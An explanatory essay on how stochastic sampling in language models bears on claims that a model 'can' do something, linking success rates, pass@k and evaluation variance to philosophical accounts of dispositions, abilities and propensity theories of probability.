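# Success rates and the claim that an AI model can do something

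## What does it mean to say that a model can do something when its answers vary?

A large language model is a computer program that replies to questions and instructions by continuing text. Developers, researchers and regulators make claims about what such models can do, for instance that a model can solve a certain kind of equation, and they usually base these claims on tests. But most models produce their replies partly by chance, so the same model may solve a problem and then fail at the same problem a minute later. A tester can measure how often the model succeeds, which is called its success rate. Whether this rate shows that the model can solve the problem is a separate question, which leads to an older discussion in philosophy about what it is for a thing to have a disposition or an ability.

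### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. From the input text, called the prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the longer text and the software draws again, until it draws a special end token or the reply reaches a maximum length. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives this procedure in its usual mathematical form.

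*Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over next tokens, paired with a sampling function that takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. The distribution is the same every time for a given text, so on this definition two replies to the same prompt can differ only because the random numbers differed.

Engineers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which makes the probabilities of the possible tokens more or less even. They can also try to remove chance with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding still leaves a little variation in practice, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs of the same prompt and found that one answer was correct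 and the other wrong in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases.

One output drawn in this way is a sample. The success rate, written p, is the probability that one sample for a given prompt, under fixed settings, is correct. In principle, one could compute it by multiplying the token probabilities along each possible correct reply and adding the results. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24. In half of its replies, the model splits the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, and 70% of those replies arrive at 408. In the other half, it states a product straight away, and 10% of those replies are right. Then p = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The single early draw that settles which method a reply follows makes a large difference to whether the reply is correct.

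Nobody can list all the possible replies to a real prompt, so testers estimate p, the probability of a correct answer, by drawing several samples and taking the share that are correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, running each task several times. The share can differ from p by chance. A model with p = 0.4 gives no correct answer in about 8% of batches of five samples.

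### Variation between samples and variation between prompts

Scores on a test vary because some questions are harder for the model than others and because the model's answers to the same question differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that question and ε is the random deviation of a particular answer. If each answer is either right or wrong, x is the success rate. The variance of the scores is the variance of x across questions plus the average variance of ε within a question. In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so with one answer per question, two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers.

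The pooled success rate, an average over the questions, does not show whether results vary between questions or between attempts at the same question. A model that scores 40% on a test of 100 problems might solve the same 40 every time and never solve the other 60, or it might have a success rate of 0.4 on every problem. "It can solve 40 of these problems" is a natural description of the first model but a strange one of the second. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on a task. The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task. The first model scores 1 and the second 0.04.

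People can also word the same question in many ways. Faghih and colleagues put about 400 questions to four models, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and drawing five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for either kind of disagreement. On a test of common misconceptions, answers from Qwen-3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. A success rate of 0.4 on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the same question worded differently.

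The share of variation that comes from random sampling depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), a study of 12,000 responses about alternative uses for plastic bottles, between 10.56% and 33.70% of the variance came from differences among responses by the same model to the same prompt. That was one open-ended task without right answers, so the figures do not carry over to mathematics or programming. They are still large enough to make comparisons based on one sample per prompt risky.

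### The fragile glass

A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property of tending to do something under certain conditions. The condition that tests a disposition is its stimulus condition, such as the glass being dropped or hit. The behaviour that shows the disposition is its manifestation, which for the glass is breaking. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter describes the standard conception, on which a stimulus and a manifestation together pick out a disposition, and some "if … then" sentence connects them.

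The simplest version of that idea is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) formulates it, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. So the glass is fragile if and only if it would break if dropped. An earlier proposal by Rudolf Carnap tied solubility to what happens when someone puts the object into water, so it did not determine whether a lump of sugar that stays dry is soluble. The conditional applies to both the dry lump and the undropped glass because it concerns what would happen. A claim about what a model can do must also cover untested cases, because it is supposed to hold before anyone types the question.

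Most philosophers who write on the subject now think the analysis is too simple. A fragile glass in thick packing material would not break if dropped, yet it still seems fragile. David Lewis imagined the reverse case, a styrofoam dish that does not seem fragile but would break if struck, because someone nearby hates the sound and would tear it apart. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the analysis by arguing that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not when struck as it stands. Both sides assume that we know what would happen if the glass were dropped or the dish struck. We can't assume this about a model that succeeds 40% of the time.

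Suppose the stimulus condition is that the model receives a certain prompt, and the manifestation is that it answers correctly. On a strict reading of "would", the sentence "the model would answer correctly if asked" is true only if success is certain. It is then false at p = 0.4, but also at p = 0.999, so hardly any claim about what a model can do would be true. The sentence "the model would answer wrongly if asked" is also false at p = 0.4, since the model answers correctly two times in five. If we weaken "would" to "might", a choice that philosophers have also debated for human abilities, the first sentence is true at p = 0.4, but also if the model succeeds one time in a million.

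Another way out is to add "other things being equal". According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, C. B. Martin, Alexander Bird and others object to this in the case of the glass. The phrase threatens to make the analysis empty, so that the glass would shatter if dropped unless it did not. D. H. Mellor thinks this risk is harmless. For a language model, the phrase fails for a more specific reason. Other things are already equal between a successful sample and a failed one, since the model, the prompt and the settings are the same and only the random numbers differ.

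Suppose the stimulus condition includes the random numbers used to sample the answer. Then "It would answer correctly if asked with these random numbers" is either true or false, at least if the software is repeatable. But the person asking does not choose the numbers, and the model answers correctly on 40% of the possible draws. Whether the model can answer the question then depends on how large a share of draws is enough, which is where the proportional account of dispositions begins.

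Treating the model as an agent rather than an object like a glass does not solve the problem of chance. Many philosophers reserve the term ability for agents, and the best-known analysis says that a person has an ability when she would perform the action if she tried. It is contentious whether a language model is an agent or tries to do anything. But a basketball player who makes 40% of her free throws does try, and "she would score if she tried" has the same problem as the sentence about the model.

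### Four things "can" might mean

In everyday speech, people infer from context roughly how much success "can" implies. That context is often missing for models, so "the model can solve this" has at least four readings. It may mean that the model solves the problem sometimes, usually, nearly always, or at least once if given enough attempts. The table applies these readings to four success rates, using illustrative cut-offs of more than half for "usually", at least 99% for "nearly always", and a 95% or higher chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples for "given enough attempts".

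| Reading of "can" | p = 0.001 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sometimes does | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It usually does | no | no | yes | yes |
| It nearly always does | no | no | no | yes |
| It does within ten attempts | no | yes | yes | yes |

Taken literally, the first reading is very easy to satisfy. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the settings cut off unlikely tokens, every reply of permitted length, including the correct one, has some chance of appearing. By that standard, any model can answer any question whose answer fits within the length limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) offers a parallel for people in Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but had no control over the result. Speakers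 who say that a model "sometimes" solves a problem presumably mean more than that a correct answer is possible, perhaps that the model solves it often enough to be worth noticing.

The last reading looks like a generous form of the first, since any p above zero yields a success eventually, but it limits the number of samples. The probability that at least one of k samples is correct is called pass@k. For ten samples, it is above 99% at p = 0.4 and about 1% at p = 0.001. The user still has to recognise the correct answer among the ten.

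On real tasks, different readings of "can do" give very different results. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied programs in which a language model operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, attempted each task of a standard test ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. In a three-run experiment with the same agent, the average success rate was about 58%. Each of these figures is a defensible answer to the question of what share of the tasks the agent can do. On about 42% of the tasks, the agent succeeded in some of the ten attempts but not all, so whether it can do them depends on the reading.

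Some of that spread comes from sources other than the random draw. The screen changes between runs, and some of the instructions are ambiguous. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what would count as success, the agent's average success rate rose from about 58% to 68%. Even at temperature zero, each of three smaller agents succeeded in all three runs on fewer tasks than its average rate would suggest. So for an agent that acts in a changing environment, p is the probability that a whole run succeeds, whatever the source of the variation.

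The choice of reading can also reverse a comparison between models. Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs of models whose average success over different wordings was within two percentage points. For 53% of the pairs, one model came out ahead if a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other if all five had to succeed. On a test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points better than LLaMA-3.1 8B when all five had to succeed and 9.3 points worse when one success was enough. A programmer who can check each attempt and try again has reason to prefer the model that does better when one success is enough, while a company whose customers each ask once and act on the reply has reason to prefer the model that does better when all five must succeed.

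"Can" is also ambiguous between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player keeps her general ability to play when she is miles from any court, but she has the specific ability only when she is in a position to play, such as at the service line with ball and racquet. Similarly, a model may have a general ability to solve problems of a certain kind, or a specific ability to solve this problem now, with this prompt and these settings. The success rate on a single prompt bears directly on the specific ability, while a claim about the general ability requires success rates on many prompts.

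The four readings apply to either kind of ability, and all four start from the success rate. Two people may agree that p is 0.4 for a given prompt and still disagree about whether the model can solve the problem. Drawing another thousand samples would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what they can conclude from a success rate of 0.4.

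## How can a disposition come in degrees?

One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional such as "it would break if dropped" is either true or false of a glass. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raised this objection to conditional analyses of dispositions in *A Gradable Approach to Dispositions* (2007). Their *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) sets out five new problems for such analyses and proposes linking a disposition to a proportion of many conditionals. A success rate is also a proportion, so the proposal may help explain what "can" means when a model succeeds only some of the time.

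### The block with one weak spot

A fragile glass in packing material would not break if dropped. Defenders of conditionals often answer this case by adding detail to the "if" clause, a strategy that Manley and Wasserman call getting specific. On this view, calling something fragile means that it would break if dropped in one very precise way, with no packing around it. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, repeats their example, in which the object is dropped on Earth from exactly one metre, through a substance with a density of 1.2 kg/m³, onto a surface of an exactly stated hardness.

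Manley and Wasserman think that no amount of detail in the "if" clause is enough. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that survives heavy blows but has one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the "if" clause describes exactly this drop, the conditional is true of the block, so the block should count as fragile, but it isn't. Adding detail cannot exclude the drop as abnormal, because landing on that corner may be as ordinary as landing on any other.

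Conversely, a crystal glass might break in every kind of fall except one. A conditional about that fall is false of the glass, although the glass is plainly fragile. So satisfying one precise conditional is not enough to make an object fragile, and a fragile object need not satisfy all of them.

Comparisons raise a different problem. On the standard theory of conditionals, "it would break if dropped" is true when the thing breaks in all the closest possible worlds in which someone drops it, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. This condition is either met or not, so if a champagne glass and a tumbler both meet it, we cannot use the conditional to say that the champagne glass is more fragile.

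Some dispositions have no particular trigger. Manley and Wasserman describe a man who talks when he is happy and when he is sad, in company and alone. He is disposed to talk, but no particular condition completes the sentence "He would talk if ...".

### A suitable proportion of cases

All four examples suggest that having a disposition depends on how many of the precise conditionals are true. Manley and Wasserman use the term C-case for a specific way in which a stimulus condition C can come about. If C is being dropped, one C-case is a drop from one metre onto concrete at a certain angle, and another is a drop from two metres onto carpet. They propose that an object N has the disposition to M when C if and only if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases. This text calls their proposal the proportional account.

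A crystal glass is fragile and a concrete block is not, even though the glass would survive at least one way of being dropped and the block would break in at least one. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler because it would break in more such cases. For talkativeness, Manley and Wasserman count any situation as a case, so a man is talkative if he would talk in a suitable proportion of all situations. The context determines what proportion is suitable, so a tumbler may be fragile to someone loading a lorry and sturdy to someone who usually washes champagne glasses.

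An earlier version of the proposal required the manifestation in most C-cases. Manley and Wasserman replaced "most" with "some suitable proportion" because some dispositions manifest less often. Their example is Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening and would do so on about a third of evenings.

It isn't obvious how to measure a proportion of cases. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and an infinite set can have as many members as one of its own parts, so simple counting gives no useful answer. Manley and Wasserman compare this to a line, where there seem to be fewer points between 1 and 2 metres than between 2 and 100, even though both stretches contain infinitely many. We can compare the stretches by length, and Manley and Wasserman hope, without being confident, that physics or objective probability can supply a similar measure for dropping-cases. Vetter would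 rather count within a finite set of cases that differ from one another as much as possible. A language model with a limit on the length of its input has finitely many possible prompts, so counting them is possible in principle, but someone still has to decide how much weight each prompt should get.

Daniel Bonevac, Josh Dever and David Sosa replied to Manley and Wasserman in 2011. They think that philosophers overrate what counterexamples can do against a whole form of analysis. They argue that even a repaired version of the objection relies on centring, an optional assumption about conditionals. In its strong form, centring means that the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so if a thing is actually dropped, the result settles whether it would break if dropped. A block that has just shattered on its weak corner then counts as one that would break if dropped. Without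 centring, other possible drops can matter too, so the conditional may be false of the block. Bonevac, Dever and Sosa add that a slightly altered version of Manley and Wasserman's own counterexample defeats the proportional account.

Their reply makes it harder to claim that the block rules out every conditional analysis. It does less to explain degrees, because a conditional without centring is still either true or false. The reply also matters for models, because under strong centring a single correct answer makes it true on that occasion that the model would answer correctly if asked, even if its success rate is one in a million.

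### A plate that breaks 99 times in a hundred

Vetter accepts that dispositions are a matter of proportion, but she asks how specific a C-case is supposed to be. She imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every dropping-case. Ordinary objects may be like this. She cites John Hawthorne's point that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the particles of a dropped plate always have a tiny chance of flying off sideways.

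An object with a 99% chance of breaking whenever it is dropped is clearly fragile, but on the proportional account as stated it may not be fragile at all. A C-case counts towards fragility only if the object *would* break in it, which on the standard theory means that it breaks in all the closest worlds where that case occurs. In every dropping-case, the object survives in a few of those worlds. There is therefore no case in which it would break, and the proportion of such cases is zero. The crystal glass with one strong spot avoids this result because all its survivals belong to a single case, while the 99% object's survivals are due to luck and occur in every case.

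Vetter's solution is to make the cases as specific as possible. Each C-case becomes a centred world, which is a possible world together with a particular object and a stretch of time. A world includes everything that happens in it, so in each case the plate either breaks or does not, rather than having some chance of breaking. The 99% object breaks in about 99% of these cases, so it is fragile. The account needs only one threshold, for the share of cases in which the object breaks.

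Manley and Wasserman considered another solution, which keeps the broader cases and weakens "would" to "would probably". Vetter notes that this may mean either that the object has a high chance of breaking in every world where the case occurs, or that it breaks in many of the closest worlds where the case occurs. Both versions need two thresholds, one for how many dropping-cases must count in the object's favour and one for how likely breaking must be within a case for that case to count.

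Vetter prefers a single threshold because it is simpler, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants two. She also objects to the version in terms of chances. It requires only that the object have the right chance of breaking, whether or not it ever breaks, so it seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking rather than to break. She does not claim to have refuted either version, and she allows that someone could justify the second threshold by showing that it explains something a single threshold cannot.

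One possible justification is that dispositions guide what we do. We handle a vase carefully because we know that many kinds of rough treatment would break it, and nobody thinks of those treatments as complete possible worlds. Vetter answers that if objects like the 99% one are relatively rare, an object that breaks in enough of her very specific cases will usually also satisfy enough ordinary conditionals, and we can rely on those. She adds that if chance is so widespread that all such conditionals are false, then we are wrong about conditionals in general, which is not a problem specific to her account.

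Such cases are not rare among language models, because most of them normally produce their answers partly by chance. A user has to judge by the probability that the model will answer her prompt correctly.

### Two models with the same average

A model that answers every prompt in a set correctly in 99% of samples closely resembles the 99% object. If each prompt is a C-case, then there is no prompt the model *would* answer correctly, in the strict sense of "would". On the unrepaired account, the model therefore has no disposition to answer any of these prompts correctly.

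Vetter's repair would treat each combination of a prompt and a set of random numbers as a case. The share of cases with a correct answer is the pooled success rate, and one threshold on this rate determines whether the model has the disposition. The two-threshold repair keeps the prompts as cases and requires a high enough success rate on a large enough share of them.

Suppose that model A always succeeds on 60% of prompts and always fails on the rest, while model B succeeds 60% of the time on every prompt. Both have a pooled success rate of 60%, so no single threshold on that rate can separate them. With two thresholds, one for the success rate on each prompt and one for the share of prompts that must reach it, the verdict depends on which threshold is more demanding.

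| Requirement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled success rate of at least 50% | yes | yes |
| Success rate of at least 90% on at least half of the prompts | yes | no |
| Success rate of at least 50% on at least 90% of the prompts | no | yes |
| Success rate of at least 90% on at least 90% of the prompts | no | no |

Model A fails any requirement that covers more than 60% of the prompts, however low the success rate it demands on each, while Model B fails any requirement that demands a success rate above 60%, however few prompts it covers. A model with a pooled success rate of 60% may reach 90% on none of the prompts, like Model B, or on as many as two thirds of them, if it always fails on the others.

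Either model has a 60% chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly on the first try. If the answer is wrong, asking again may help with B but never with A. Someone who has learned which questions A can handle can rely on it completely for those, but B isn't completely reliable on any question. Real systems may have features of both. The desktop agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested always succeeded on some tasks, never on others and only sometimes on the rest.

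These contrasts seem to meet Vetter's demand that a second threshold explain something. She could reply that a single threshold is enough if we ascribe many narrower dispositions, one for each prompt. At a threshold of 90%, A has the disposition to answer correctly for 60% of the prompts and B has it for none. At a threshold of 50%, A still has it for 60% of the prompts, and B has it for all of them. This works, but anyone who says that a model can solve *most* of the problems needs a second threshold for "most". Two thresholds therefore seem necessary for the claim that "the model can solve most of these problems", while one may be enough for the claim that "the model tends to get this kind of problem right".

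In a later paper, Vetter describes a pair of people who resemble the two models. Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her, even slightly, and never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her, politely ask her to wait or fail to give her the dessert she wanted. They may get angry in roughly the same proportion of cases, but Vetter thinks Betty is more irascible because so many different circumstances can make her angry. The situations that anger Ann are also easier to avoid.

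If variety counts in this way, model B has the stronger disposition to succeed, since it sometimes succeeds on every prompt. By the same reasoning, it has the stronger disposition to fail. So we can't tell from variety which model is better at the task, and someone who cares about avoiding mistakes may well choose model A.

### How much is suitable?

Vetter's other objection concerns the word "suitable". Linguists usually explain words such as "can" and "must" by how many of the relevant possible worlds they involve. "Can" requires at least one, "must" requires all, and "probably" requires most, or some other high proportion. If the proportional account explains words such as "fragile" in the same way, we should be able to say roughly what proportion they require.

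Vetter's examples suggest that no single proportion of cases is suitable for every disposition. An ordinary fragile thing breaks in perhaps 70% or more of the cases in which someone drops it, while Fred becomes violent on about a third of evenings. Manley and Wasserman think fragility may be a disposition to break in any situation. The proportion would then be taken over all situations, and because fragile things spend most of their time safely in cupboards, they break in perhaps less than 1% of them. The suitable proportion can thus lie almost anywhere between "at least one" and "all", and Vetter concludes that no informative quantifier corresponds to it. Defining the suitable proportion as whichever one makes the right things count as fragile, which is the obvious answer, doesn't explain what fragility is.

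A model may reply in French to 99% of French prompts and to 1% of all prompts. Either figure can support the claim that the model is disposed to reply in French, depending on whether the stimulus condition is a French prompt or any prompt.

Vetter prefers to drop stimulus conditions altogether. A thing is then simply disposed to break, and it has that disposition if it breaks in a suitable proportion of all possible cases, subject to some general restrictions, such as that the laws of nature are the same as ours. Since most of these cases are uneventful, the required proportion can be low for every disposition, a little above bare possibility. Everyday words such as "fragile" and "soluble" support her view, because they name what the thing may do and leave out the trigger.

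She develops the idea in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, where a fragile thing is one that can easily break. Breaking in one possible case is not enough, because even bricks and steel bridges break in some. A fragile thing must break in more possible cases than they do, and the context decides how many more. "Breakable" is less demanding, since anything that has broken once was breakable, even if it was not fragile.

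One difficulty is that some dispositions seem to have a trigger, such as the disposition to sneeze near flowers. Vetter treats the trigger as part of the manifestation, so the disposition is that flowers can easily make the hay fever sufferer sneeze. She also doubts that intuitions about the phrase "disposed to" are good evidence. In a large collection of American English, she found 341 uses of the phrase, none of which ascribed a lasting tendency of this kind to a physical object. She suspects that philosophers hear a hidden "if" in the phrase because of their theories.

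Manley and Wasserman objected in 2011 that a low proportion is sometimes not enough for a disposition. In their example, an atom would stay intact in a fair share of the situations that the laws of nature allow, but in some contexts we would still not call it disposed to stay intact. Vetter replies that stability is the absence of a disposition to fall apart, and that an absence can require a high proportion. To be robust, for example, a thing must remain unbroken in most cases.

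Her reply suggests a way to separate two claims about models that people often confuse. On her view, "the model can solve this" would require only a few successes among the possible cases. "The model is reliable at this" would mean that it doesn't easily go wrong, which would require success in nearly all of them. By this standard, Model B has some ability on every prompt but is reliable on none. But if "can solve" works like "breakable", a single success is enough, so almost any model can solve almost anything.

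### From dispositions to abilities

Vetter treats both dispositions and abilities as kinds of possibility. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, also treats the two in closely related ways but thinks that bare possibility is too weak for abilities. On her success view, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the agent's modal success rate. Which situations are relevant and what rate is sufficient depend on the context of the person who ascribes the ability.

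On Jaster's view, a failure counts against an agent's ability only if she intended to do the thing. Someone who wants to dance but wants even more to sleep, and so stays at home, has not shown that she can't dance. It must also be possible for the agent to have the intention. A patient in a coma would probably raise her arm if she intended to, because the closest worlds in which she has the intention are worlds in which she is awake. The simple conditional analysis therefore wrongly implies that she can raise her arm. On Jaster's view, if we hold the coma fixed, there are no relevant situations in which the patient intends to raise her arm. Calculating her modal success rate would then mean dividing by zero, so she has no sufficiently high rate and lacks the ability.

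The difficulty in applying the success view to a model is saying what corresponds to the intention. Suppose that a model declines to answer 30% of a set of questions and answers the rest correctly. The relevant success rate is 100% if a refusal counts as not trying, and 70% if it counts as a failed attempt. Jaster extends the success view to abilities that do not involve intentional action, such as smelling or digesting, so the view does not require models to have intentions. But a tester still has to decide whether to count refusals as attempts.

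Jaster explains degrees of ability with the same proportion. The more reliable of two archers is the one who hits the target in a larger share of the relevant situations in which she intends to hit it. Reliability is not the only thing that matters, however. Two pianists may both get through a piece every time, though one plays it beautifully and the other badly. Jaster therefore also gives each performance a value for achievement, from 0 for something too poor to count as a performance at all to 1 for an ideal one. In her simplified model, the overall success rate is

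SR = (m × R) + (n × A),

where R is the proportion of successes, A is the average achievement over all the relevant situations, and m and n are weights that depend on what matters in the context. Situations without a performance contribute 0 to the average.

Suppose one pianist gets through the piece in nine situations out of ten, with an achievement of 0.5 each time. Another gets through it in six out of ten, but always perfectly. For the first pianist, R is 0.9 and A is 0.45. For the second, both are 0.6. If reliability and achievement have equal weights of 0.5, the first scores 0.675 and the second 0.6. If the weights are 0.2 for reliability and 0.8 for achievement, the first scores 0.54 and the second 0.6. Two listeners who agree about every performance can therefore rank the pianists differently because they weight reliability and achievement differently.

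Jaster says that the average is only one way to measure achievement. Sometimes the best performance matters instead, and for an emergency doctor the worst performance may matter. When an answer is simply right or wrong, every success has an achievement of 1, so A equals R. If the weights add up to 1, the formula then gives the ordinary success rate. The formula makes more difference for essays or computer programs, which can be better or worse.

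If every prompt counts equally, models A and B have the same degree of ability on this view, since each succeeds in 60% of the relevant situations. The difference between them appears when we narrow the relevant situations to a single prompt. Jaster distinguishes general abilities from specific ones in the same way, by holding more or less of the agent's circumstances fixed.

Jaster separates the modal success rate from what she calls the track record, the proportion of successes among the situations in which the agent actually intended to act. An archer who has shot three arrows and hit the target each time has a perfect track record, but in other possible situations she might miss most of her shots. The ability depends on the modal success rate, and the track record is evidence about that rate. For a model, the answers a tester has collected are a track record, while the success rate p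 also covers samples nobody has drawn.

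## Is a success rate a property of the model?

Jaster distinguishes an archer's track record from the ability behind it. Philosophers of probability disagree over a similar distinction. Some think a probability is a fact about a record of results, and others think it is a fact about whatever produced them. If a model answers 17 × 24 correctly in 40 of 100 samples, both sides agree about the record but disagree about whether 0.4 describes anything beyond it.

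### Records and tendencies

On the simplest frequency view, which John Venn held in 1876, the probability of an outcome is its share of the actual results in some finite set. This makes probabilities easy to find, but it has strange consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. A coin nobody tosses has no probability of landing heads, a coin tossed once has a probability of 0 or 1, and every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased. Similarly, a model would have no success rate on a prompt nobody has sent, and after five samples its rate could only be a multiple of 0.2.

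Other frequentists define an outcome's probability as the value its frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. An untested prompt can then have a success rate, but the rate depends on an imaginary infinite series of trials, and no finite set of results strictly rules out any value for it. Richard von Mises, who held a version of this view, concluded that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. By the same reasoning, it would be meaningless to ask how likely a model's next reply is to be right.

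Karl Popper wanted to make sense of probabilities for single events, such as the probability of 1/2 that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce certain results. Suppose someone mixes a few throws of a fair die into a long series of throws with a loaded one. The frequency of sixes in the whole series will be close to the loaded die's, but each throw of the fair die still has a one in six chance of landing on six. Popper used a case like this to argue that the probability depends on the conditions that produce a throw, whatever series the throw is in.

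Charles Peirce had a similar idea in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", much as a person has a habit. He thought of this tendency as a property of the die, while Popper attributed it to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. A success rate is therefore a property of the model on Peirce's view, and of the model, prompt and settings together on Popper's. Popper's view fits better, because a different prompt or temperature can change the rate while the model stays the same.

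Propensity theorists also disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to produce. *Varieties of propensity* (Gillies, 2000) divides their theories into long-run and single-case theories. In long-run theories, a set-up has a propensity to produce a certain frequency over a long series of repetitions. In single-case theories, it has a propensity to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. For example, a long-run theory gives a fair die a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. A single-case theory gives it a weak tendency to land on three on the next throw. Gillies prefers the long-run version because he thinks nobody can test claims about a single case.

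A success rate of 0.4 can mean that a model succeeds in 40% of attempts over the long run, which matters to a tester comparing models, or that its next reply has a 40% chance of success, which matters to a user who will ask once. These meanings are easier to connect for a model than for a person. A person remembers her first attempt at a problem, so her second takes place under different conditions. A tester can usually give a model the same prompt a thousand times in separate conversations, with no trace of the earlier attempts.

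### Does a propensity explain anything?

Critics object that propensities are empty explanations. If we ask why a coin lands heads half the time and are told that it has a propensity to do so, we seem to have learned nothing. Elliott Sober compares this answer to that of the doctor in Molière's play who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Christopher Hitchcock similarly argues that the word "propensity" tells us little about what the property is.

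This objection is weaker for language models. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.83. If the software samples from the model's probabilities without altering them, the success rate is 0.83, and anyone with access to the model can find this out before drawing any samples, which nobody can do with a coin. If only 6,000 of 10,000 samples were then correct, we would conclude that the software was not working as described. So the tendency has a known basis in the calculation that the model performs on the prompt.

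This works only for short replies, and only if the company that sells access to the model reveals the probabilities. The 0.83 is also a success rate only if the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities. With greedy decoding, the model produces the correct word every time, even though its probability is still 0.83.

*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* contains a more basic objection, that Popper's account is circular because we cannot say what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probabilities. Reading off the 0.83 does not answer this objection. We learn what the probability is and where it comes from, but we must already understand what it means to draw a word with probability 0.83. Someone who uses propensities only to describe models, and not to define probability, can accept the objection.

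### Tendencies do not run backwards

Paul Humphreys raised a different problem in 1985. On the standard definition, the probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

As long as neither A nor B has probability zero, we can also calculate the probability of B given A. But tendencies seem to run only from causes to effects. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but it makes no sense to say that a positive result has a tendency to have come from a sick patient. Humphreys concluded that propensities are not probabilities in the standard sense.

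Suppose a model's success rate is 0.4 on 17 × 24 and 0.8 on 12 × 34. Both products are 408. Someone finds the reply "408" in a log and wonders which question it answers. If users send both questions equally often, the probability that it was 17 × 24 is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. If they send 17 × 24 nine times as often, the probability is about 82%. The model and its settings are the same in both cases, so this probability depends on what users ask and is not a tendency of the model.

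One reply is to change the mathematics. Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, argues that the paradox disappears if propensity theorists adopt Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which treat conditional probability as basic, and also deny that any propensities run backwards. But he thinks a more general problem remains, because the axioms sometimes require a conditional probability for two events that have no causal tendency between them. Humphreys is not satisfied with any of the replies, and maintains in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* that single-case conditional propensities cannot be standard probabilities.

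Anjum, Mumford and Myrstad, in *Conditional Probability from an Ontological Point of View*, also reject the standard definition, for reasons that go beyond Humphreys's. If A and B are both almost certain, the definition makes each almost certain given the other. It is then highly probable that the sun will rise tomorrow given that snow is white, although the two are unrelated. They propose that a conditional probability should rest on a real connection, which dispositions supply. A match has a propensity to light if someone strikes it, and this propensity determines the conditional probability. Since the propensity belongs to the match, there need not be a reverse propensity from the flame to the striking.

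A defender of the standard definition could answer that "given that snow is white" only means that we set aside the cases in which snow is some other colour, and doesn't imply a connection. I think statisticians do use the phrase this way, so the example does not show that their formula is wrong, but it suggests that statisticians and propensity theorists are talking about different things.

A success rate avoids the problem for a simpler reason. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* that statisticians often use "the probability of A given B" when B just sets a parameter of the distribution, such as the number of times someone tosses a coin. The prompt in a success rate works the same way, so we can say how likely a correct answer is for a given prompt without saying how likely anyone is to send it.

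### Fixing the seed

The software that draws the tokens usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so if the rest of the software is repeatable, the same seed also gives the same reply. The success rate of 0.4 is then the share of seeds that lead to a correct answer, and it may seem that no individual reply has a 40% chance of being right.

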